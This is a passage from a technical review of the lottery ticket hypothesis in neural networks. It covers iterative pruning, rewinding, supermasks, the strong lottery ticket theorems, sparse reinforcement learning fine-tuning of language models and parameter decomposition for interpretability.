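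j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ| is the number of weights in the full network. The subnetwork must therefore learn at least as fast and at least as well with far fewer weights. The name comes from the idea that a large network contains a huge number of subnetworks, one of which may happen to have good initial weights.

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) "seeks out and trains" a well-initialised subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. SGD is the standard training method, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples. The conjecture could be false even if the hypothesis is true, because the hypothesis is only that a subnetwork could learn alone, not that SGD seeks it out when training the full network.

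### Iterative magnitude pruning

To find tickets, Frankle and Carbin used a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Save the network's random initial weights.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest 20% of the remaining weights to zero permanently.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values, and repeat from step 2.

After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, which is 21% after 7 rounds and 3.5% after 15. Every round includes a full training run, so finding a ticket takes many times more compute than training the network once.

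Their first test used LeNet, a three-layer network with about 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Accuracy was highest with 13.5% left, about 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. With 3.6% left, or about 9,500 weights, the subnetwork matched the full network in training speed and accuracy. Its accuracy began to fall below the full network's when 2.9% of the weights were left.

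As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random weights. These networks already lost accuracy with 21% of the weights left. The ticket of that size with its original weights reached its lowest loss 2.5 times as fast and was half a percentage point more accurate, so the pattern of connections can't fully explain the ticket's performance. The ticket's weights also moved further during training than the weights outside it, so the original weights were not simply close to their final values.

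The effects were larger in small networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full network and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate. Pruning LeNet once instead of in rounds also produced tickets, but they had to be larger.

### Failure at scale, and rewinding

The procedure failed in deeper networks at their usual learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). Frankle and Carbin could find tickets in these networks only by lowering the rate or by warmup, which means raising it gradually from zero at the start. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared tickets with two controls at high sparsity. The figures are test accuracies in percent, and ResNet-50 classifies the photographs in ImageNet:

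| Network | Full network | Ticket, reset to initial weights | Random pruning | Ticket's mask, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| VGG-16 with warmup | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| VGG-16, standard training | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 73.4 |

The standard deviations are below 0.2, so the ResNet-50 ticket was probably slightly better than random pruning. But it recovered only 0.6 of the 3 points between random pruning and the full network.

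Frankle and colleagues fixed this with rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values at a later step k instead of step 0. ResNet-50's subnetworks began to match the full network when k was about 5 epochs into training, or 5.5% of the way through. For ResNet-20, a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, 500 of 63,000 steps were enough.

A subnetwork rewound to step k starts from partly trained weights rather than random ones, so Frankle and colleagues call it "matching" instead of a winning ticket, although many researchers use "ticket" for both. The claim that the subnetwork can be trained alone becomes weaker as k increases. If k is the last step of training, the claim is only that one can prune a trained network without losing accuracy, which researchers already knew in 1989.

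### When two training runs reach the same solution

To find out why a few hundred steps make such a difference, Frankle and colleagues developed instability analysis. They made two copies of a network at step k and trained both to the end, showing them the same images in different random orders and with different random distortions. This gave two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂. They then measured the test error E along the straight line between them:

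instability = max_α E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ [E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

Here α runs from 0 to 1. If the instability is below 2 percentage points, they call the network stable and the two solutions linearly mode connected, meaning that the error does not rise noticeably along the straight line between them.

A network with a single weight shows how early training can have this effect. Suppose its output is w²x, its task is to copy x, and its loss is (w² − 1)². The loss is zero at both w = 1 and w = −1, but it is 1 at w = 0, halfway between them. If two copies start at w = 0.01, noise from the first few examples could send one to w = 1 and the other to w = −1. If they start at w = 0.5, both will almost certainly end at w = 1.

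LeNet was stable from the start. In the larger networks, copies made at step 0 ended so far apart that the error on the path between them rose to the level of random guessing. The full ResNet-50 became stable after 18 epochs. Its pruned subnetworks became stable after about 5, when they also began to match the full network's accuracy. In the other large networks, subnetworks also became stable and began to match full accuracy at about the same step. The learning rate changes that had made tickets work in deeper networks also made those tickets stable.

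This is good evidence that stability and accuracy are related at high sparsity, but stability does not guarantee accuracy. Randomly pruned LeNets were nearly stable and still less accurate than the full network. Networks with plenty of weights can also train well without being stable at step 0, as the full ResNet-50 does. Even random pruning was harmless in ResNet-20 when more than 80% of the weights remained, and in VGG-16 when more than about 17% remained.

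### Signs

A ticket combines a mask from the end of training with weights from the beginning, so the mask must carry something useful from the first training run to the second. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tried to identify what that was in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* by changing the surviving initial weights in four small networks. They replaced the weights with new random values, shuffled them, or set them to a constant of typical size for the layer. All three versions did worse than the original ticket. But when each new value had the same sign as the weight it replaced, all three trained well, and the constants did as well as the original weights.

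In these networks, the signs of the initial weights mattered, not their exact sizes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training can easily adjust a weight's size but has difficulty moving the weight through zero. The single-weight network behaves this way because its loss rises to 1 between the two solutions.

The values given to the removed weights also affect performance. Freezing them at their initial values usually gave worse results than setting them to zero, although neither choice lets them learn. Weights that end up small have often been moving towards zero, so zeroing them moves them further in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by zeroing only the removed weights that had moved towards zero and freezing the others at their initial values. The resulting networks did as well as ordinary tickets at low sparsity and better at high sparsity. Applying a mask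 to an untrained network can also raise its accuracy above chance.

A later study of larger networks found that transferring signs without sizes wasn't enough. *Find a Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) traces this to the normalisation layers, which rescale activations using a few learned parameters. Its experiments kept the masks and signs of pruned, trained networks and gave the weights new random sizes. Networks that kept their trained normalisation parameters recovered nearly all of their accuracy, while those whose normalisation parameters were also reset did no better than if the signs had been ignored.

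Oh and colleagues then changed how they trained the network that supplies the signs. At every step, they used a random mixture of the current and initial normalisation parameters, so that the network would not come to depend on the trained values. The full ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 75.26% on ImageNet, and the pruned networks had these:

| Network | 27% of weights left (%) | 14% left (%) |
|---|---|---|
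| Ordinary pruned network, trained weights kept | 75.11 | 74.58 |
| New random sizes, mask and signs from that network | 73.20 | 71.94 |
| New random sizes, mask and signs from the modified training | 74.65 | 73.65 |

The last network is still 0.6 points below the full network at 27% and 1.6 points below it at 14%. Oh and colleagues describe finding a winning ticket as an open problem.

Zhou and colleagues kept the signs that the weights had before training, while Oh and colleagues took the signs from the end of training and applied them to unrelated random weights. The second result therefore doesn't depend on a lucky initialisation. The useful information came from training the first network, and much of it remains when each weight is reduced to positive, negative or zero.

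### The region around a solution

The mask may also guide the second training run back to the solution that the first one found. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) found that a ticket starts in the same basin of attraction as the pruned network that supplied its mask, meaning that training from either leads to the same solution. After training, the two networks also made very similar predictions. To test whether tickets are easier to train, they measured gradient flow, the squared length of the gradient, which estimates how much the next training step will lower the loss. Tickets had gradient flow as poor as that of other sparse networks.

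With 80% of its weights removed, ResNet-50 reached 75.75% accuracy when trained from its weights at step 5,000, compared with 76.75% for the full network and about 70.6% for sparse networks trained from new random weights. A VGG-16 ticket trained on ImageNet never exceeded 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning a known solution, which makes them poor at finding new ones.

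*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same idea geometrically. If each weight is one dimension of a space, setting some weights to zero confines the network to a flat slice of that space. At high sparsity, a round of pruning produced a matching subnetwork only when the new solution was linearly connected to the previous one. The mask must therefore define a slice that passes through the low-error region around the current solution.

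The neuron from the section on pruning scores has two correlated inputs and trained weights (1, 1.2). Setting its first weight to zero raises the loss by 1, which is too much if we accept a rise of at most 0.25. But retraining can then move the second weight to 2.1 while the first stays at zero, which leaves the loss only 0.19 above its original value. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the loss would rise by at least 1 whatever the second weight was, so retraining couldn't help.

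This also helps explain why pruning works better in rounds. Removing more weights at once moves the network further from its solution, and it can tolerate less distance when the loss curves more sharply. Retraining between rounds lets the weights readjust, which produces new small weights to remove. When Paul and colleagues instead continued training at the low final learning rate, the weights didn't readjust this way, and that version fails to find matching subnetworks.

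Each solution was connected to the next, but the solutions could drift over many rounds. In ResNet-50, the error rose along the straight line between the earliest and the sparsest matching solutions. A ticket from the last round may therefore be quite different from the network the procedure started with.

### Features in a toy network

In large networks it is hard to see what a subnetwork has kept. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, therefore trained small networks on logical formulas. Each formula is true if at least one of its clauses is true, and each clause is true if all four of its input variables are. The network receives the variables mixed together by a matrix C₀. Multiplying its first layer of weights, W₁, by this matrix undoes the mixing:

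C₁ = W₁C₀

Each entry of C₁ shows how strongly one neuron responds to one variable. After training, neurons that count as evidence for the formula often have four positive entries for a clause, and neurons that count against it often have one positive and three negative entries. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes.

They gave several kinds of network the same budget of 256 first-layer weights. To choose the ticket's mask, they trained a full network and scored its weights in the style of Optimal Brain Surgeon:

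| First layer | Weights | Accuracy | Full network's codes found at the same neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, full | 256 | 0.707 | – |
| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 0.736 | 20% |
| 32 neurons, ticket from initial weights | 256 | 0.767 | 53% |
| 32 neurons, full | 512 | 0.771 | 100% |

Before training, about 37% of positions were within one sign of a code under both the random mask and the ticket's mask. The ticket's advantage was that a larger share of the positions that later became codes started this close, 69% compared with 55% under the random mask.

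After the ticket was retrained, a code often appeared on a different neuron than in the full network. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of codes but not each neuron's role. They claim this only for small networks that compute logical formulas, and leave open whether it extends to larger ones.

### Pruning before training, and the shuffling check

If tickets exist at the start of training, finding them without first training the full network would be useful. SNIP tries to do this by scoring each weight on its product with the gradient. *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* (2020) introduced GraSP, which prunes the weights whose removal least reduces the length of the gradient. SynFlow uses no data and scores each weight by the strength of the paths that run through it.

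In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested whether methods that prune before training identify particular weights. They shuffled each mask within its layers, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but in random positions. A layer's mask of (1, 0, 0, 1), for example, might become (0, 1, 1, 0). Accuracy stayed the same or improved for SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning. Drawing new initial weights did not affect accuracy either. When the mask comes from magnitude pruning after training, either change lowers accuracy.

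The useful information in these masks was therefore how many weights to keep in each layer. For magnitude pruning before training, even these numbers come from the method used to set the initial random weights, which usually gives weights in different layers different typical sizes. When Frankle and colleagues gave the weights in every layer the same typical size, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that neither reinitializing nor shuffling had much effect on the distribution of the surviving weights.

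Frankle and colleagues also inverted the scores, keeping the weights that each method rated least important. Accuracy fell for every method except GraSP, which did equally well with the weights it was designed to remove. This is strong evidence against the proposed explanation for why GraSP works.

These results contradict SNIP's assumption that its scores can pick out useful connections before training. But when Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning later in training, accuracy improved, and shuffling began to lower it. So the weights may not contain the information these scores depend on until training has begun.

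### Searching for a whole mask

Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, attribute part of the failure to scoring weights one at a time, which ignores how they interact. Their method trains the full network briefly, freezes its weights and gives each weight a probability of being kept. It then adjusts all the probabilities together by gradient descent, using soft masks with values between 0 and 1. The aim is to bring the sparse network's predictions close to those of the frozen full network while keeping a set number of weights. Finally, it keeps the weights with the highest probabilities and trains them.

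The masks pass the shuffling check, since shuffling them lowers accuracy. The method is also much faster than iterative pruning with rewinding. These are the results for ResNet-20, whose full version has an accuracy of 92.1%:

| Weights removed | Concrete Ticket Search | Rewinding |
|---|---|---|
| 98.2% | 81.7% in 7.9 minutes | 83.5% in 78.7 minutes |
| 99.3% | 74.0% in 7.9 minutes | 68.3% in 95.2 minutes |
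| 99.7% | 58.8% in 7.9 minutes | 55.7% in 108.3 minutes |

The new method is more accurate than rewinding only at sparsities where both are far less accurate than the full network, so none of these subnetworks is a winning ticket. With 90% of ResNet-50's weights removed, the new method reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for rewinding and 74.8% for the full network. Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that it does not match rewinding at the sparsities where rewinding loses no accuracy. The search also starts after some training, about 7.5 epochs for ResNet-20, so it doesn't find tickets among random initial weights.

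### Disagreement about the hypothesis and its value

Researchers disagree about whether the evidence supports the original hypothesis. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, consider the evidence strong that the hypothesis holds broadly. Frankle (2023) makes a narrower claim in a later doctoral thesis, also called *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The thesis claims that typical image networks contain subnetworks that can be trained alone from an early point in training, but from initialisation only in small-scale settings.

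The narrower claim fits the experiments better. The failures in large networks don't strictly refute the original hypothesis, which is only that a suitable mask exists, because iterative pruning may have failed to find it. But for the same reason, the original hypothesis is very hard to disprove.

Lottery tickets have had little practical value so far. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that finding a ticket still requires training the full network, which undermines the goal of saving computation, and that it is unclear how much current hardware would gain from scattered zeros. They quote Frankle as saying in 2023 that he didn't think people should be researching lottery tickets, although he thought the original paper had lessons for how to do science. Jeffares and van der Schaar think the work has been useful mainly for teaching researchers about sparsity and training, and they credit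 it with influencing more efficient ways to store and fine-tune models.

Arora and Teuscher note that nearly all of this work is on image classification. The advantage of pruned language models over small ones trained from scratch (see the section on pruning scores) does not test the hypothesis, because the pruned models kept their trained weights.

### Learning alone and working inside the full network

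A winning ticket shows that certain connections, with certain starting values, are enough to learn a task, but not that the full network performs the task with those connections. In the AND network from the first section, either neuron A or neuron B could have learned the task alone, but the full network needs both.

Real networks also seem to have more than one possible ticket. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) describes training a network several times from the same initial weights with the data in different orders. Magnitude pruning removed partly different weights each time. This counts against the strongest version of Frankle and Carbin's conjecture, that the initial weights alone determine the winning subnetwork. Training could still select one of several candidates, and it does something similar in Bebchuk and Shavit's toy networks,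 turning some promising positions into codes and abandoning others, mostly on neurons that already have many near-codes.

In one of their runs, the ticket could learn the task almost as well as the full network, but the trained network also depended on the weights outside the ticket. The trained full network was 97.8% accurate. When they kept only the quarter of the first-layer weights that belonged to the ticket, at their trained values, accuracy fell to 72.5%. When they reset those weights to their initial values and trained them without the others, accuracy reached 96.3%.

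## Random and untrained subnetworks that also work

A winning ticket has to be trained to do its task, but some subnetworks of a random network perform well without any training. A pretrained language model can also learn a task when only a random 1% of its weights are trained, and almost any random 1% will do. These results make it harder to argue that a subnetwork must be special just because it performs well.

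### Supermasks

An untrained network classifies images into ten categories with about 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing. In their study of initial signs, Zhou and colleagues also found masks that raise this accuracy far above chance while every remaining weight keeps its random initial value. They called these masks supermasks.

Their first supermasks came from ordinary training. They trained a network, selected the weights that ended up large without changing sign, and applied that mask to the untrained network. Replacing each surviving weight with a constant of the same sign improved the results further. They then learned masks directly, by giving each weight a probability of being kept, drawing a new random mask at every step and adjusting the probabilities by gradient descent. These are the accuracies of small networks:

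| Mask and weights | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask from training, initial weights | 79.3 | 24.0 |
| Mask from training, constants with the initial signs | 86.3 | 41.0 |
| Learned mask, initial weights | 95.3 | 65.3 |
| Learned mask, constants rescaled to make up for removed weights | 98.0 | 76.5 |
| No mask, trained weights | 97.7 | 78.3 |

Only the weights are untrained. The search for a mask used labelled images, as ordinary training does, and the mask stores the result at one bit per weight. The MNIST network has about 266,000 weights, so it has 2^266,000 possible masks.

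### Edge-popup

Drawing a new mask at every step makes the gradients noisy, because the same subnetwork almost never recurs. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the probabilities with scores. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and uses only the top k% of each layer. The weights stay fixed, and training changes the scores:

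s_uv ← s_uv − α · (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u · w_uv

Here w_uv is the weight from neuron u to neuron v, Z_u is the activation of u, I_v is the total input to v, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the activation is 2, the weight is −0.5 and the slope ∂L/∂I_v is 0.3. The positive slope means that the loss would fall if v's input were lower. The weight would lower that input by 1, so including it should reduce the loss. With α = 0.1, its score rises by 0.03. Scores for weights outside the current subnetwork are updated the same way, so those weights can return.

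The first two factors after α multiply to give the gradient for the weight, so the full term is the weight times its gradient. SNIP computes this product once, before training. Edge-popup keeps the product's sign and recomputes the product as the mask changes, so the scores can respond to which other weights are present.

On ImageNet, Ramanujan and colleagues applied edge-popup to a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million weights, each set to a constant with a random sign. The subnetwork it found had 20.6 million of these weights and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Training all the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%. In *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025), edge-popup's average accuracy was also noticeably lower than ordinary training's in every case.

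### The strong lottery ticket theorems

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that, without any training, matches a trained network. Researchers call this the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved a version for fully connected networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, σ(x) = max(0, x). For any target network with l layers and bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network with 2l layers has, with high probability, a mask that brings its output within ε of the target's on every input vector of length at most 1.

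This proof requires the random network to be wider than the target network by a factor of about d⁴l², where d is the width of the target's layers and l is the number of layers. For two layers of width 100, that factor is 400 million, before accounting for the precision of the approximation. The proof approximates each target weight with a single random value. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a sum of several random values.

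Suppose the target weight is 0.62 and the random candidates are 0.44, −0.83, 0.17, 0.91 and −0.35. The closest single candidate, 0.44, is off by 0.18, but 0.44 + 0.17 = 0.61 is off by only 0.01. In a simplified network, the candidates are the incoming weights of five linear neurons that receive the same input x, and the next layer adds their outputs. Removing the other three neurons leaves 0.61x, close to the target of 0.62x.

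Five candidates have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and each further candidate doubles that number. The range of the subset sums grows much more slowly, so each added candidate roughly halves the gaps between them. George Lueker proved in 1998 that a number of candidates proportional to log(1/ε) is enough, with high probability, to approximate any target between −1 and 1 to within ε. The table compares the two approaches for candidates drawn evenly from −1 to 1. The last column uses the formula 3 log₂(1/ε), from an experiment by Pensia and colleagues.

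| Precision ε | Average draws until one candidate is close enough | Candidates when adding a subset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 60 |

ReLU neurons need one more step because they output zero for negative inputs. For a positive weight w, the proof writes wx = σ(wx) − σ(−wx), where σ is the ReLU function, and approximates each term with its own neurons. The random network therefore needs two layers for each target layer. Its width must be about d log(dl/ε), which is close to the best possible for networks of fixed depth. A d-by-d matrix has roughly (1/ε)^(d²) versions that differ at precision ε, and a network with n weights has only 2ⁿ masks, so n must be at least about d² log₂(1/ε).

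Pensia and colleagues rebuilt a trained digit classifier with 397,000 weights from 3.7 million random numbers, about nine per weight. Its accuracy stayed at 97.19%. The computation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores and required the trained weights as targets. The theorem shows that a good mask exists, but not that one can find it without training something. Malach and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask in every case.

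They also show that the choice of unit to remove matters. Removing only whole neurons from a random two-layer network is no more powerful than training just its last layer, and can't efficiently reproduce even a single ReLU neuron.

### Attention layers and very wide layers

Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2026), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended the result to transformers. An attention head's match between query and key depends only on the product of the query and key matrices. By the subset-sum argument, masking two random matrices can approximate this product, or that of the value and output matrices, so attention needs no extra layers. For H heads and inputs of width d, the internal width of each random head must be about d log(H d^(3/2)/ε).

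The proof assumes that the inputs and target weights are bounded and that the random query and key weights come from an unusually wide range. For whole transformers, it also assumes no normalisation layers, although nearly all current language models have them. In a synthetic test of one attention layer, the error halved for about every 12 dimensions added. Otsuka and colleagues also used edge-popup on randomly initialised GPT-2 models, which have normalisation layers. Making the query and key weights about 2.8 times larger than usual gave better subnetworks, whose loss approached that of trained models.

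*A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proved a result about subnetworks that are still to be trained. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the output. In a very wide layer many neurons have similar weights, so a few can replace a whole group if each gets a multiplier. For example, if three neurons have incoming weights 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, we can drop the middle one and count each of the others 1.5 times. The total count and the sum of the weights both stay at 3, while the sum of the squared weights changes only from 3.02 to 3.03. If we keep more neurons, we can match the sums of higher powers too.

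Wang and colleagues can reduce d neurons, each described by m numbers, to a number of order (log d)^m. The smaller network ends with nearly the same predictions as the original when it is trained with suitably rescaled gradients. It includes multipliers, so it is not simply a masked version of the original. The proof assumes that the predictions are a smooth function of the initial weights. How far deep networks can be compressed is an open question.

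The bound is useful only when m is small. Ignoring constants, it reduces 10,000 neurons to about 85 if m = 2, but gives about 66,000 if m = 5, which is no reduction. A neuron in a large language model has thousands of weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that real data may vary along far fewer dimensions.

### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

In research on fine-tuning, a mask usually determines which weights are trained. The other weights keep their pretrained values but are still used in every computation, so the "subnetworks" in this research depend on the rest of the network to work.

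Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6–15% unchanged.

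A weight counts as "unchanged" here if its values before and after training, stored in the bfloat16 format, differ by at most 0.00001. Near 0.02, the values this format can represent are about 0.0001 apart, so smaller changes can disappear in rounding. Supervised fine-tuning is subject to the same rounding, so the comparison still shows that reinforcement learning changed most weights much less.

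Weights seem to stay unchanged mainly when the model is trained on answers similar to those it already gives. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one test. DPO, which Mukherjee and colleagues count as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. A penalty for moving away from the original model made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without).

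The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers and matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues then went back to the starting model and trained only those weights. With one algorithm, the resulting model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8% after full training. By their standard, 90.5% of all weights matched between the two trained models, which they describe as nearly identical. That figure includes the roughly 80% of weights that neither run changed. Only about half of the trained weights matched.

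About 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in a second run with a different random seed, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The Jaccard index of the two sets of changed weights is 0.43, versus 0.22 by chance.

### A random 1% is enough

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, tested whether it matters which weights reinforcement learning can change. In three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights, they chose 1% of the weights in each matrix at random and froze the rest. They then trained the models on mathematics and sorting names, two kinds of task whose answers a program can check.

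With 20 different masks per setting, nearly all runs matched or exceeded full training. Any two masks had a Jaccard index of about 0.005, as expected by chance for random sets of 1%, so the evidence for many "tickets" is the masks' performance rather than their low overlap. Training 0.05% of the weights worked about as well as full training or slightly worse, but performance fell sharply at 0.01%. Training a random 1% also worked better than training only the first or last layer.

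Adewuyi and colleagues explain this by the small number of directions that matter. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and its output depends only on their sum. To raise the sum by 1, training can add 0.001 to every weight or 0.1 to any ten of them. Two sets of ten with no weight in common can work equally well. Training ten weights instead of 1,000 requires steps 100 times larger. The learning rates in the experiment follow this pattern, at 0.000001 for full training, 0.0001 for 1% of the weights and 0.001 for 0.1%.

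For a small change Δ to the weights, the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions is about

½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the predictions respond to each direction of change. The explanation assumes that F is large in only r directions, that each of these directions is spread over many weights, and that every training step is small. A random set of sufficiently more than r weights can then produce nearly any change in the predictions that a full training step could. In the smallest model, Adewuyi and colleagues estimated r at about 44.

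This estimate is weak evidence because it comes from 150 gradients, which can span at most 150 directions. It also doesn't explain where training fails, because 0.01% of that model's weights is 49,000, about 1,000 times the estimated number of directions.

The explanation does not necessarily conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the total change to nearly every matrix had almost full rank, so it was not confined to a few directions within the matrix. Adewuyi and colleagues reply that their own study measured gradients instead of total changes, and that a few directions can still dominate a matrix of full rank. The two findings are also about different spaces. If every training step added a multiple of the identity matrix, all the steps would lie along one direction in the space of weights, but the total change would have full rank.

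Reinforcement learning may not be needed to explain the small number of directions. Adewuyi and colleagues attribute it to implicit limits on how far each reinforcement learning step moves the model. But they also cite earlier work in which training a random 0.001% of the weights matched full supervised fine-tuning on language tasks. They argue that the two results have different mechanisms, but a more general redundancy in pretrained models could explain both.

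The experiments lasted only 100 or 150 steps, and training with masks collapsed more often than full training. Training only the super weights failed, which suggests that the choice of weights can also matter in other settings.

### What finding a working subnetwork shows

Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that there is no single privileged subnetwork. Their results show that training doesn't have to change one particular set of weights in these models and tasks. But full training can still tend to change the same weights in different runs, as the overlap between Mukherjee and colleagues' runs suggests, even if it could succeed without changing them.

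Suppose a researcher identifies 1% of a model's weights as its "reasoning weights" and shows that training only these improves the model's performance in mathematics. Training a random 1% might well improve it too, so the result would not show that the model uses the selected weights for reasoning. The researcher would need to compare them with random sets of the same size, using the best learning rate for each.

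Similarly, searching for a mask that makes part of a trained model perform a task alone can create the behaviour instead of finding the part of the model that produces it. Pensia and colleagues' theorem covers every target network of a given size at once, so a large enough random network contains one subnetwork that recognises handwritten digits and another that labels every 3 as an 8, although the whole network does neither. Running the same search on a network with random weights would help to show how much of the performance comes from the search.

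This risk is smaller when there are fewer parts to choose from. Specifying which 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads belong to a circuit takes fewer than 100 bits, compared with up to 266,000 bits for a mask on the small MNIST network.

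## Splitting weights into components, and training models with few weights

If a model's mechanisms don't line up with its weights, neurons or attention heads, no mask over these units can separate them.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a two-by-two matrix, and the inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). We can write the matrix as a sum of two pieces:

[[3, 1], [1, 3]] = [[2, 2], [2, 2]] + [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

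The first piece turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into zero. The second turns (1, −1) into (2, −2) and (1, 1) into zero. Each input needs only one piece, but each piece is spread over all four entries. Setting just the top-right entry to zero therefore damages both mechanisms, changing the output for (1, 1) from (4, 4) to (3, 4) and the output for (1, −1) from (2, −2) to (3, −2).

Each piece has rank one, meaning it is a product uvᵀ of two vectors. Its output is u multiplied by the dot product of v and the input. The matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in many other ways. Splitting it by columns gives [[3, 0], [1, 0]] and [[0, 1], [0, 3]], but then both inputs need both pieces. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the split by columns would be better. Parameter decomposition searches for the split in which each input needs as few pieces as possible. It can use more pieces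 than the matrix has rows or columns, which also lets it separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

### From gradients to random ablations

The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, made each piece a full set of weights for the whole network. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each piece contributed, added up the k highest-scoring pieces, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with it. Every piece takes as much memory as the original network. The user has to choose k in advance, and even in toy models only a narrow range of settings worked. The gradient-based estimates of contribution are often poor.

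Their replacement confines each piece to one matrix and gives it rank one. In a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a piece then takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. It also replaces the gradient estimates with ablations. A separately trained importance function predicts a value g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. The method then multiplies every piece by a mask m:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

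W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 and the piece stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance function together so that the network with the masked matrices W′ gives the original output. A penalty on g stops the function from marking every piece as needed. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some that the earlier method could hardly handle.

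### Why the ablations should be adversarial

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. It has four aims and five losses:

| Aim | How the method pursues it |
|---|---|
| The pieces sum to the model's weights | A remainder matrix makes the sum exact, and one loss keeps the remainder small |
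| Each input needs few pieces | One loss penalises the sum of g^p over all pieces |
| Any set that contains the needed pieces gives the model's output | Two losses measure the KL divergence from the original output, one with random masks and one with adversarial masks |
| Each piece is simple | Each piece has rank one, and one loss penalises pieces that many inputs need |

The third aim is stricter than requiring that the needed pieces be sufficient on their own. Suppose piece A adds 5 to a logit and piece B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces together would count both as unneeded. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so both are needed under the stricter rule.

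Random masks test many such combinations but can miss rare ones. For example, the continuous version of the OR network with ten duplicate pieces has the output min(1, m₁ + … + m₁₀), which is 0 when all ten masks are 0. If the importance function wrongly gives all ten pieces a value of 0, random masks will almost never reveal the mistake, because ten random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 only once in about 3.6 million draws. The adversarial loss searches for bad combinations by gradient ascent, adjusting the r values to make the output as wrong as possible. This search can also fail, especially where small changes to the masks don't affect the output.

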